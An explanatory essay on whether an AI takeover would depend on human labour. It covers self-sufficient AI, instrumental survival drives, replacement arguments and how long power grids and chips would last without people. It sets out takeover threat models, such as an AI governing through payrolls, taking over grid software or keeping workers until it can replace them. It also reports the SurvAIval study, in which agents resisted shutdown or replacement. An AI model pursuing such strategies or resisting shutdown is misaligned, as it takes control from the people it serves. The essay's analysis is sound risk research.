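# Would an AI Takeover Need Humans? Dependence, Self-Sufficiency and Scenarios of Replacement

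## What does it mean for an AI takeover to need humans?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to make the most consequential decisions about the future, pursuing goals that are undesirable by human standards. The theme is older than the electronic computer. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", features manufactured workers who revolt, and in 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines might take control. A research literature on the possibility has grown since the early 2000s, much of it about how capable AI software might become, what goals it might pursue, and whether people could correct it.

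AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres, which draw electricity from power stations that need constant upkeep. The chips eventually fail, and the factories that make new ones depend on mines, chemical plants and shipping. This whole system, from the quartz mine to the data centre's cooling system, is the AI production stack, and people still do much of the work in it. An AI system that took power would therefore have to keep those people working or find a way to do without them.

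### Misalignment and takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. The word is also used more loosely, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three senses. Some researchers call a chatbot misaligned when it makes up facts, because it fails at the task its users set. Others apply the word to a recommender system that polarises its audience, even if the system does exactly what its designers wanted. In the third, narrower sense, which is the one tied to takeover, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". A chatbot that makes up facts does harm through incompetence, but a takeover would require a system that is good at bringing about results and aims at the wrong ones. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*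 (Carlsmith, 2022) draws a similar line, defining "misaligned" behaviour as unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives in particular.

An AI has goals in this sense if its behaviour steers towards some outcomes and away from others. It can have such goals without being conscious or hating people.

Definitions of takeover differ on whether the AI must seize anything. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the term for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. The definition at the head of this section is broader, since it depends on who ends up deciding and not on how they got there. A society that handed its decisions to misaligned systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, would also have undergone a takeover. (Scenarios differ in other ways too, such as how fast events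 move and whether one AI system or many take control.)

Replacement, as distinct from takeover, means that autonomous systems come to do what people did and hold what they held, whether or not the people survive. Robots could do most of the work in an economy while humans stayed firmly in control, which would be extensive replacement without a takeover. An AI could also take over with very little replacement if it governed a workforce of several billion people.

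### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Discussions of takeover often run together three outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define separately:

- Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of it if anyone survived.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse means the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable human civilisation, although people may still be alive.
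- Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, together with every realistic means of getting it back. People may remain numerous and even prosperous.

None of the three implies either of the others. Human populations are scattered and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor. Extinction could happen without a separate stage of collapse, and disempowerment need not involve a disaster at all. Claims of permanence also need separate evidence because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failure to recover by a given date does not show that recovery is impossible.

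The outcomes would also have very different consequences for an AI that still relies on human workers. It could disempower people and keep employing them, but killing them all would eliminate its workforce. A collapse might be nearly as bad for it as extinction, because millions of survivors growing their own food would not help a data centre whose grid had failed and whose chip suppliers had vanished.

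Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build decent day-to-day lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Permanent disempowerment, as defined above, is irreversible disenfranchisement. It can occur without incapacitation. An AI that grew rich and hired people might leave their daily lives intact, or improve them, while excluding them from the decisions that shape civilisation.

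### Three kinds of need

Whether an AI takeover needs humans is three separate questions: whether the AI would need people's help to seize power, to keep running afterwards, and to grow by adding chips, power stations and copies of itself.

An AI could need humans as labour without needing them as allies. Suppose that it makes a fortune in the markets, buys companies through intermediaries, and comes to govern through contracts and payrolls. The engineers at its power stations do not have to support it, or even know who ultimately pays them, but if they walk out, it loses its electricity. The reverse is also conceivable. An AI with a complete robotic industry might need a few human accomplices to get past a military command system, and nobody after that.

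In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss an extreme form of dependence on human labour. They consider a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions while people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thinks this is theoretically possible well before robots can do everything people do, though he does not think people would put up with it, and hopes they would not. The AI would not need human judgement or expertise, but it would still need human labour in any mines and crawl spaces where its machines could not work.

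An AI's need for humans comes in degrees, depending on how many people it needs and what skills they must have. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems. She would like someone to map the whole production stack and track how that number falls. Once it reached the thousands or hundreds, an AI might need only a small group of coerced people or willing defectors, rather than the cooperation of an entire economy.

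Bales adds that an AI would have a motive to control human labour only if it were strong enough to gain power over people yet weak enough to profit from their work. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists, since any system able to overpower humanity might be able to do the work better itself. But a system could be strong in the abilities that win power and weak in others. For example, software that excelled at finance, persuasion and hacking would still profit from human labour in a world with few useful robots.

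### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's essay *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) gives the clearest description of an AI that no longer needs people. She wanted a milestone less ambiguous than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can disagree for a long time about whether a given model meets that standard.

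Her alternative, set out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is a completely self-sufficient AI population. This population includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human being suddenly dropped dead. In a note to the essay, she qualifies "indefinitely" as meaning until growth runs into hard physical limits.

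This test is demanding because, just to keep running, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on, probably by operating large numbers of robots. To multiply, they might first shrink their models or make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and construct the buildings and power sources for the chips. To grow by many orders of magnitude, they would also need new science to solve the resulting shortages of materials and damage from their own pollution.

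Of the three kinds of need, Cotra's definition covers both upkeep and growth, but not the seizure of power. An AI population that could repair its machines but never add to them would not meet her definition, although it might last a long time without people. In practice, upkeep and growth are less distinct than this suggests, because chips wear out. An AI that wanted to run for decades would need to make new ones, and that requires most of the production stack.

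Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. Society could decline to let an AI system run the whole production stack even if it were able to. Planned Obsolescence gives the example of power stations, which people might go on building and maintaining by hand even though an AI could do the work through robots. If everyone then died, the AI systems might struggle to build the robots they needed before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that they might find a creative way out. Testing a model in a laboratory therefore couldn't establish that AI had become self-sufficient, because that also depends on the state of the world's factories and power grids.

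Cotra counts this as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work once AI can do it. She thinks anyone who doesn't expect this disagrees with her about the future, whereas a dispute over "AGI" may only be about words. She forecasts that a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. But if firms automate more slowly than the technology allows, AI could be able to do without people long before it actually does.

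She also expects an ambiguous transition period in which AI systems do most of the research and development, robots are common, and people still do scattered tasks throughout the stack. Nobody would know whether the remaining workers were replaceable. Some might be there out of habit or because a regulation required it, while others supplied something that everything else depended on. An AI system considering whether it could manage without them might be as unsure as everyone else, and could find out only by trying.

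### Why an AI would act to keep itself running

Dependence on people constrains an AI only if the AI has some reason to keep existing. Machines have no evolved fear of death, but the computer scientist Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that their goals give them a reason. A machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to prevent that.

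*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the point more generally. If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, in many situations the agent could advance that goal by continuing to exist. It then has an instrumental reason to survive, even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. The further ahead the goal extends, the more future conditions matter to the agent. For example, next year's supply of chips matters to an AI with a century-long project but not to one that only has to finish a calculation by Friday.

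Bostrom observes that software can copy itself or move between bodies, so the survival of its goals may matter more to it than the survival of any one copy. Such an AI might accept losing most of its hardware if a successor with the same goals kept running somewhere, though that successor would still need electricity and spare parts.

Present-day AI agents already show this kind of pattern. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 simulated scenarios where a user handed the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or pass its work to a replacement. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse such outcomes in 26.4% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents blocked the user's preferred outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced deletion and 12% when they faced restriction.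 Like Omohundro, Zhang and colleagues attribute the incentive to the agent's objective rather than to a survival instinct. The gap between the two Google models suggests that self-preservation varies a good deal with how developers build and train a system.

Philosophers have disputed how general the incentive to survive is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds that such an agent would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but would have no general tendency to preserve itself. An agent with random desires may value a future without itself as highly as a future with itself. This is a reason to doubt that almost any intelligent agent would seek to survive. The argument applies less to systems that people build to carry out long projects, because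 those systems' goals are far from random and usually require the system to be switched on.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI may have many goals at once. Survival could serve one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences, so we cannot infer what the AI will do until we specify all its goals and their weights. This objection is fair, and calling the AI misaligned does not answer it, because a misaligned AI could still have some goals that restrain it. The argument from survival therefore applies only to AI systems whose strongest goals are long-term and depend on their own continued operation. Such a system has reason to preserve whatever keeps it running, including people for as long as they maintain its power stations.

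## Are machines more durable and more useful than people?

An AI that relies on human workers has reason to keep them only while no machine could do their jobs as well or as cheaply. Writers since the nineteenth century have argued that this situation is temporary, because machines will prove both more useful and more durable than people. As a series of premises, the argument is:

1. Machines will come to do every useful task at least as well as people do.
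2. Machines last longer than people, or cost less to renew.
3. Competition, or deliberate choice, favours whatever is more useful and more durable.
4. Therefore machines will replace people.

No single author states it in quite this form, and some lean almost entirely on one premise. The conclusion concerns replacement, not extinction.

### Butler, Moravec and Warwick

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler argued that machines' usefulness to people plays the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He thought this process would eventually make humanity "the inferior race", and that machines would keep people much as people keep horses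 and dogs.

Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to supply their fuel, repair them and build new ones. If humanity died out, the machines would be in serious trouble. Butler thought this dependence would last until machines had reproductive organs. He found such organs hard to imagine, but expected that people might develop them, since people stood to gain. Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI uses much the same thought experiment.

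Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, added an economic mechanism to the argument. In *Mind Children* (1988), he placed the turning point where Butler had, at the moment when machines can handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". *The Age of Robots* (1993) forecasts four generations of general-purpose robots leading to that point, each lasting about a decade. The first would enter factories and offices between 2000 and 2010, and the last would match human reasoning in the 2030s. Cheap robots would displace workers in one industry after another, as global competition pushed companies to use them.

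Progress has fallen well behind the early part of this timetable. Manufacturers now build humanoid robots by the thousand, but even Cotra, who expects fast progress, describes them as not very useful yet. Moravec did see why physical work might be among the last work that machines take over. By 1993 his university had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable. He concluded that machines find reasoning easier than perceiving and acting, while to people reasoning feels harder.

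Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, based his argument on intelligence rather than usefulness. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), he noted that many animals are stronger or faster than people, and concluded that people dominate the earth because they are more intelligent. He expected machines to become more intelligent still and end human dominance, perhaps with people living as slaves or pets. In an interview with the writer Roy Christopher, he said that people owe their position to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it", so anything with more of both will probably be in charge. For him, the remaining question was whether machines can be more intelligent than people.

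But that last step leaves out the condition about power. Warwick says in the 1997 article that an intelligent network with no way of physically affecting the world could take over banking and the stock exchange but not much else. In his example, the network gains more power because armed forces connect it to missiles and pilotless aircraft, and then cannot switch it off without leaving themselves vulnerable. On this account, greater intelligence leads to machine rule only if people give machines the means of acting on the world or the machines can build those means themselves.

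### Three senses of durability

Premise 2 is ambiguous because "durable" can describe a single body, the information that body carries, or a lineage that keeps producing new bodies. Only the information is clearly more durable in machines than in people.

In "Superhumanism", a 1995 *Wired* profile by the journalist Charles Platt, Moravec complains that individual people live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate and they die. Some machines outlive their makers, but they tend to be simple or constantly maintained. At present, the robots that might take over human work wear out far sooner than people do, and the chips that run AI wear out too.

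Knowledge is easier to preserve in a machine than in a person. When an experienced engineer dies, most of what the engineer knew is lost, except what colleagues learned or someone wrote down. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it again. In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, argues that living things must stay active and reproduce to preserve their genetic information, which takes considerable resources. A digital system can save its state as data and resume later on another machine of the same type, so it could lie dormant through a crisis in which an animal would starve.

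This advantage depends on someone or something keeping working computers in existence, because a stored copy does nothing until a computer runs it. A thousand backups of an AI model would survive the loss of any one data centre, but they would be useless if nobody could make a computer.

People are strongest in this third sense of durability, that of a lineage. *Homo sapiens* survived for hundreds of thousands of years before farms or factories existed. Human bodies wear out within a century, but they can make new ones out of food. *Artificial life* (2021), a review of research on building lifelike systems, lists self-repair and self-replication among the properties that living systems have and traditional technologies lack. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which considers whether AI systems built on language models count as alive, discusses the objection that such a model isn't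 self-sustaining because it depends on machines and code it does not make.

The physicist Max Tegmark presents the same contrast as an advantage for machines. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Life's third act* (2017), he says evolution required the brain to be "self-assembling, self-repairing and self-reproducing", and that the life people create doesn't have to meet those requirements. Engineers can therefore use materials and temperatures that no organism could tolerate, but the resulting machine can't repair or reproduce itself, so something else has to do both.

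Machines need not reproduce the way animals do, with each one making its own young. Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) suggests that a complicated machine is really "a city or society", whose parts each have their own breeders. A network of mines, foundries and workshops builds steam engines, though no steam engine ever built another. A machine lineage would be a network of this kind with no people in it.

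Counting labour alone, such a lineage can keep up its numbers only if each robot works for more hours in its lifetime than other robots must spend repairing it and building its successor. Those hours include a fair share of the mining, smelting and chip-making. If a robot lasts 20,000 working hours and takes 5,000 to repair and replace, a quarter of all robot work goes on upkeep and succession. A tougher robot that lasted 40,000 hours but took 25,000 to repair and replace would use up more than 60%. A lineage of less durable robots can therefore be easier to sustain than one of tougher robots. But if there is even one essential part that the robots can't make, the lineage fails once the spares run out, however little work upkeep and succession take.

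*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) proposes a list of 21 "self-sustaining technologies" that AI systems would need to maintain themselves. They include self-diagnosis, spare parts, the upkeep of semiconductor factories, energy supply, a sense of touch, and ethical rules for dealings among AI systems. Yamakawa compiled the list partly by asking ChatGPT. He then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century away) under four conditions: full human support, remote support, no support on Earth, and no support in space.

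In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human support fell, with self-replication and resource acquisition among the hardest items. Yamakawa concluded that an AI without human help would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent. But in the fifth run, Gemini reversed the order, rating independence easiest for AI systems alone in space and placing most of the technologies within a few decades. Yamakawa suggests why this might be right, citing factors such as plentiful sunlight and a stable environment, but warns readers not to trust any of the ratings too much. An earlier Gemini run in a similar setting supports this warning, because it gave the opposite order. We can therefore infer very little from the 100-year figure about when anything will happen.

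The list is more useful than the ratings. Yamakawa notes that faster computers speed up research on learning methods but do not speed up experiments on physical processes in the same way. An AI might therefore improve the software items on the list quickly and still be held up by factories and spare parts.

### Human bodies and robot bodies

Even if machines could not sustain their own lineage, they might be so much better at work that people would use them wherever they could. People can already transfer one robot's skill to every robot of the same design by copying the software, whereas every human apprentice has to start from the beginning. Butler wrote in *Erewhon* that the machine "needs no slumber, when man must sleep or drop". A person in a full-time job works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the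 Center for AI Safety also expect AI systems to think at least hundreds of times faster than people.

Machines can also go where people can't. Moravec points out in *The Age of Robots* that the sunlit vacuum of space is benign for mechanics and electronics but deadly for "the wet chemistry of organic life". Machines do still malfunction in space, and Yamakawa names radiation, temperature changes and vibration as the leading causes. But a robot needs no air, and losing one is only a financial loss.

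The human body has advantages over machines that are easy to overlook. In a discussion with Cotra about self-sufficient AI, Lee says that a human body, given the right inputs, can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in a wide range of situations. A prototype robot, by contrast, might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery, and need repair after a few days. A cut finger also heals by itself, and Lee doesn't think anyone knows how to achieve that with conventional manufacturing. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers have built airliners but are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch and flies as efficiently as a real one.

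Lee considers repair as important as ability. If a motor in the elbow grinds down after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, no business will want it. When he visited the delivery company Starship six years earlier, he expected its simple four-mile-an-hour sidewalk robots to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal, but that hasn't happened. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability, repair, the human labour needed for maintenance, and thin margins. He adds that for most tasks, a company can do better with a simple fixed robot that does 90% of the job and a person who carries the parts over to it.

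Human hands also have a great many touch sensors, which help people judge how much force to use to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderates the discussion between Cotra and Lee, summarises the roboticist Rodney Brooks as arguing that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record the signals behind human dexterity, so an AI has no recordings to learn from. Collier also gives the usual reply, which is that robots can use different senses, as self-driving cars make up for weaker cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers).

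Damon Binder, an economic researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thinks the hardware has been good enough for a long time. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Their use was limited because they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines did skilled work when a human operator supplied the intelligence from a distance. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

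Binder answers worries about robot hands by pointing to the split-hook prosthesis, a pair of rigid, cable-operated fingers with no sense of touch, which amputees use to farm and weld. An AI with enough skill and patience might likewise manage with crude grippers, and it needn't work at benches designed for people, since a tool can bolt straight onto a robot's arm. In an interview with Dike Blair, Moravec had similarly blamed the shortage of robots on computation more than on mechanics. Cotra also leans towards thinking that robots lack good "brains" more than good bodies.

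This is strong evidence about dexterity, because a person with a hook can weld, so welding does not require a human hand. It is much weaker evidence about durability, because the remote manipulators and industrial arms had technicians to look after them and the amputee has a body that heals. Lee accepts part of the case. He says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with, for example, bigger knobs, but he does not make the same allowance for robots that keep breaking.

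But how much breakdowns matter depends on the alternative. A robot that ran around the clock for a week and then spent a week in the workshop would still average 84 working hours a week, about twice as many as a person. A factory owner might reject it because each repair cost more than a month's wages. An AI with no people left to hire would only need its robots to be able to do the repairs and still have enough time for other work. Lee's doubts therefore weaken the prediction that businesses will soon replace their workers more than they weaken the claim that an AI could get by on bad robots if it had to. He partly concedes this when he says that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could use humanoids that break down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

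### Useful to whom?

The third premise, that competition or choice favours what is more useful, depends on who is choosing. In Butler's letter, people choose, and machines succeed by serving them. Engines replaced horses in this way because they were more useful to farmers and armies. Farmers were not competing with tractors, and they kept their farms.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec observes that a company can replace a worker with something more efficient, but under present law its owners remain owners until they sell. He sees a danger in this for everyone else. If robots run farming and manufacturing while people earn their living by entertaining one another, money flows to the robot industries and does not come back, because robots buy no entertainment. He proposes taxing the industries to pay the whole population a pension, starting at an ever younger age. Robots would have no vote,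 and companies would survive by inventing things for increasingly jaded human customers. Some customers may also want a human to do the work, and Binder gives babysitting and singing as examples. In this future, machines have replaced people as workers, but people are still the owners, voters and customers, and the third premise gives no reason for them to lose those positions.

Moravec reaches a fuller replacement only by changing the rules of selection. Companies move their research into space, and some of them lose their parent firms on Earth. People who want to exceed human limits give up their legal status as humans and leave as well. In space they have no customers to please and no taxes to pay, and an entity that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". Success there depends on the ability to survive and expand, which may have nothing to do with usefulness to anybody. The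 four-step argument sounds stronger than it is because the meaning of "useful" shifts from serving others to surviving and expanding.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the harsher kind of selection could take hold on Earth. They borrow three conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different models, base new ones on the successful ones, and drop the rest. People still do the selecting, but Hendrycks and colleagues call their influence nominal, because a company that picks a safer but less competitive system may lose to one that doesn't. Selection can also favor traits that no customer asked for. For instance, an AI companion that people grow attached to is harder to switch off, even if it does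 them no good.

To show where this might lead, they imagine a new species of human that never dies of old age, gets 30% faster at thinking and acting each year, and can produce adult offspring instantly for a few thousand dollars. It seems clear to them that this species would end up with more influence over the future than ordinary people. That is hard to dispute, but the comparison with AI assumes that machines can reproduce on their own, which they can't yet do. A copied AI model can start work immediately only if a computer is ready to run it, and making that computer still takes a long chain of human workers. Until machines can do that work, people can slow or redirect their spread, although competition makes it hard for any one company or country to do so alone.

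### Predicting replacement and endorsing it

Someone can believe that machines will replace people without believing that this should happen. Butler expected machines to become supreme and called for "war to the death" against them, with every machine destroyed. Warwick's article is also a warning, and the notice for a talk he gave to BCS Edinburgh (2001) describes physically linking people with machines as a way for humans to stay in control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for safety regulation and international coordination to weaken the evolutionary pressure they describe.

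Moravec welcomed the prospect. In *The Futurist* (1999) he calls intelligent machines "children of our minds", which will learn human skills and share human goals and values. Yamakawa and the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo go further. In *Life revolution scenario* (2023) they propose transferring the governance of technology from humans to a society of digital life, arguing that people armed with weapons of mass destruction may wipe themselves out.

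The main reply to the prediction of replacement is that it holds only under certain conditions, several of which depend on what people do. Nobody has yet built a line of machines that can renew itself, and if one appears in the near future, it will be because people spent a great deal of money building most of it. Butler thought they would, because each step would profit somebody. His argument is a serious reason to expect replacement, but it rests on human incentives, which laws and agreements can change, and not on machines being more durable than people.

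The value claim faces a different objection, which is that being useful means being good for some purpose, and people are not valuable only as a means to getting work done. If a machine can do a nurse's job better, that may be a good reason to give it the job, but it is no reason to think that the nurse's life matters less. Success in competition doesn't show greater value either, because, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, "Amoral competition can select for traits that we think are immoral." *Eigenism* (2026), which sets out an ethics for a shared human and AI future, supports keeping digital records from which a lost person or AI might one day be reconstructed. But it rejects treating biological existence as "a temporary stepping stone" and calls for protecting existing humans and AIs in their present forms.

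Some people would accept successors that share human values. In a comment published with Yamakawa's essay on digital life form societies, a reader asks for "worthy heirs to humanity", with human feelings and values, and regards handing the future to unfeeling machines as a surrender. Moravec's enthusiasm for the mind children also depends on their sharing our goals and values, as he expects they will. A misaligned AI by definition would not share them, so even his argument doesn't support replacement by one.

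Yamakawa and Matsuo's case is harder to dismiss because it appeals to the survival of life as a whole rather than to usefulness. It depends on digital societies being more peaceful than human ones. Yamakawa argues that they could be, since digital beings can lie dormant when nobody needs them and so need not multiply without limit. But he also says that among living things thrifty groups lose out to greedy ones, and he doesn't show why the same would not happen among programs. A single AI that copied itself without restraint could crowd out the dormant ones unless something stopped it. People would have to be confident that such an AI would be stopped before they gave up control, because they might not be able to take it back.

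## Would an AI that killed everyone destroy itself?

An AI that killed everyone today would lose the people who keep it running, so some writers conclude that it would destroy itself. That depends on how long power stations, chips and robots would last unattended, and on how much human work the AI could take over before this equipment failed.

### What would fail first

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and many of them work far from any data centre. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee mentions miners, loggers and the technicians who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables. Others run power stations, repair transmission lines, deliver fuel, and replace broken parts in data centres.

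Electricity would fail first. *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, Una's reply to a reader of the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, estimates how long North American power stations would run if their staff disappeared within a few hours. The question was a joke, but Una is a power engineer who had spent months in control rooms and consulted other specialists.

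| Power source | How long it might run unattended | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many plants shut down within 12–18 hours | Nobody answers critical alarms, which come every 1–3 hours, or bulldozes coal onto the conveyor |
| Natural gas | 1–3 days | Pipelines lose pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | The plant requires a response from its operators |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment fails |

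The grid would probably fail before its most reliable stations did, because each shutdown disturbs the voltage and frequency that the others depend on. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. This estimate is old, and coal, which supplied 51% of US electricity when Una wrote, supplies far less now. Gas turbines need less attention than coal plants, and Una once worked at a gas plant that ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. A modern grid might therefore last somewhat longer, but probably not weeks longer.

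Grids can also collapse when fully staffed. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all their power in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises the official investigation, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Engineers restarted the system from "black-start islands", small areas around power stations that can start up without outside electricity. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, with trained staff in both countries working on it.

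Data centres can run on backup power only for a limited time. *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* explains that their batteries usually last between one and thirty minutes, which is meant to be long enough for generators to start. Most operators use diesel generators and store the fuel on site, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026), but somebody has to deliver more once the tanks are empty.

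A data centre could even run out of fuel while the grid was working. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes how a fault on one transmission line on 22 July 2026 led data centres in Northern Virginia to move roughly 3,000 megawatts of demand onto backup power. The grid operator PJM says that data centres may do this even during routine disturbances. Some then stay disconnected. NS Energy describes a control scheme that counts voltage disturbances and, typically after three in one minute, keeps the data centre on backup until someone reconnects it manually. Power Magazine reports that this kind of scheme kept about a gigawatt of demand off the grid for hours in 2024. A technician can easily reconnect a data centre, but an AI with no technician or robot on site might be unable to.

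All these timescales assume that the AI does nothing to prepare. Una considers a slower disaster in which operators have time to plan. They would split the grid into islands, cut off most customers, and disable any alarm that might shut down a plant unnecessarily. Hydroelectric plants could then run until an essential part wore out, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more before refuelling. Coal plants had 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand, which could last six months or more at reduced output. An AI that controlled the grid's software could do much of this itself, and with everyone dead it would have no other customers to supply, so it might have months of power instead of a day.

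### How long chips last, and who can make them

Chips would outlast an unattended power grid. The best evidence on how long they last comes from Titan, a US supercomputer with 18,688 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, reports that these GPUs failed after about 2.8 years on average. Titan may be a pessimistic guide, because some of its GPUs failed much earlier than expected and replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. *GATE* assumes a failure rate of 0.3 a year, which, if constant, would leave about 22% of chips working after five years and 5% after ten.

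Newer chips also break down and need backups. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examines two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI system that uses Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. It projects that bigger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cope with GPU failures. An AI could free up that capacity for some time by running fewer copies of itself, but eventually it would need new chips.

Making chips depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how of experienced workers that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings one particular machine needs to avoid one particular problem.

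Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI systems to do this work, because automating it is profitable. She adds that AI systems may become able to work out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments, doing them badly at first and then improving.

The first answer is strongest for chip factories and weaker for their suppliers. Collier, the moderator, points out that the chipmaking stack has thousands of components, and that companies have less reason to train an AI on the obscure ones. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn those jobs along with many others, much as language models learned to write essays and answer history questions from the same broad training. Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks. The remaining workers are there to fix machines when needed, the work where unwritten knowledge matters most.

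Cotra's second answer is harder to assess, because nobody knows how fast a very capable AI would learn physical work. The survivors in Lee's story would still have billions of workers and every other industry. An AI alone on Earth would have neither, but it could share whatever one copy learned with all the others. Even so, an advanced chip takes around three months to make, so an AI learning by trial and error would often wait a long time to find out whether a change had worked.

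### Heninger's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, wrote in 2022 that defeat by a powerful AI could be at least as deadly as every person on Earth dropping dead at once. Jeffrey Heninger, in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone fell over dead in something like today's society, the AI would probably be doomed too. His argument runs roughly as follows:

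1. AI systems need electricity and working chips.
2. People supply both, using skills that are hard to copy.
3. If an AI killed everyone before it could do this work, it would eventually stop running.
4. An AI with long-term goals needs to keep running in order to pursue them.
5. So an AI with long-term goals has strong reason not to kill everyone until it is confident that it can do the work itself.

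Heninger puts the lifetime of a GPU at five to seven years. He adds that each step in chip production has only a few key companies, scattered across the world, whose expertise other organisations have found difficult to copy. Cotra similarly writes that AI systems which wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us".

Heninger accepts that a brilliant AI might work everything out after killing everyone, but says it could be confident of this only if it had already tested its skills. Without such tests, it would be risking its own survival. Good robots would help but would not guarantee success, since most people have good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn.

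Heninger argues that people would notice if an AI first tested whether it could run the industries it depends on, because it is much easier to find out whether an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals. But people may want the AI to do those things, which weakens the argument. If chipmakers and power companies hand over their operations to save money, the AI can practise openly, on their instructions, and observers would have no reason to see the test as a threat.

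The AI could also spare the experts it needs and enslave them or persuade them to help. Heninger replies that it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are spread around the globe, and that this is much harder than winning over a small, selected group. He is right that a few thousand engineers would not be enough if their factories still depended on millions of other workers. But an AI does not have to persuade people to do jobs they already do for wages, so it could leave the whole workforce in place until it had learned what it needed. That would be a takeover, or preparation for one, without the sudden death of everyone.

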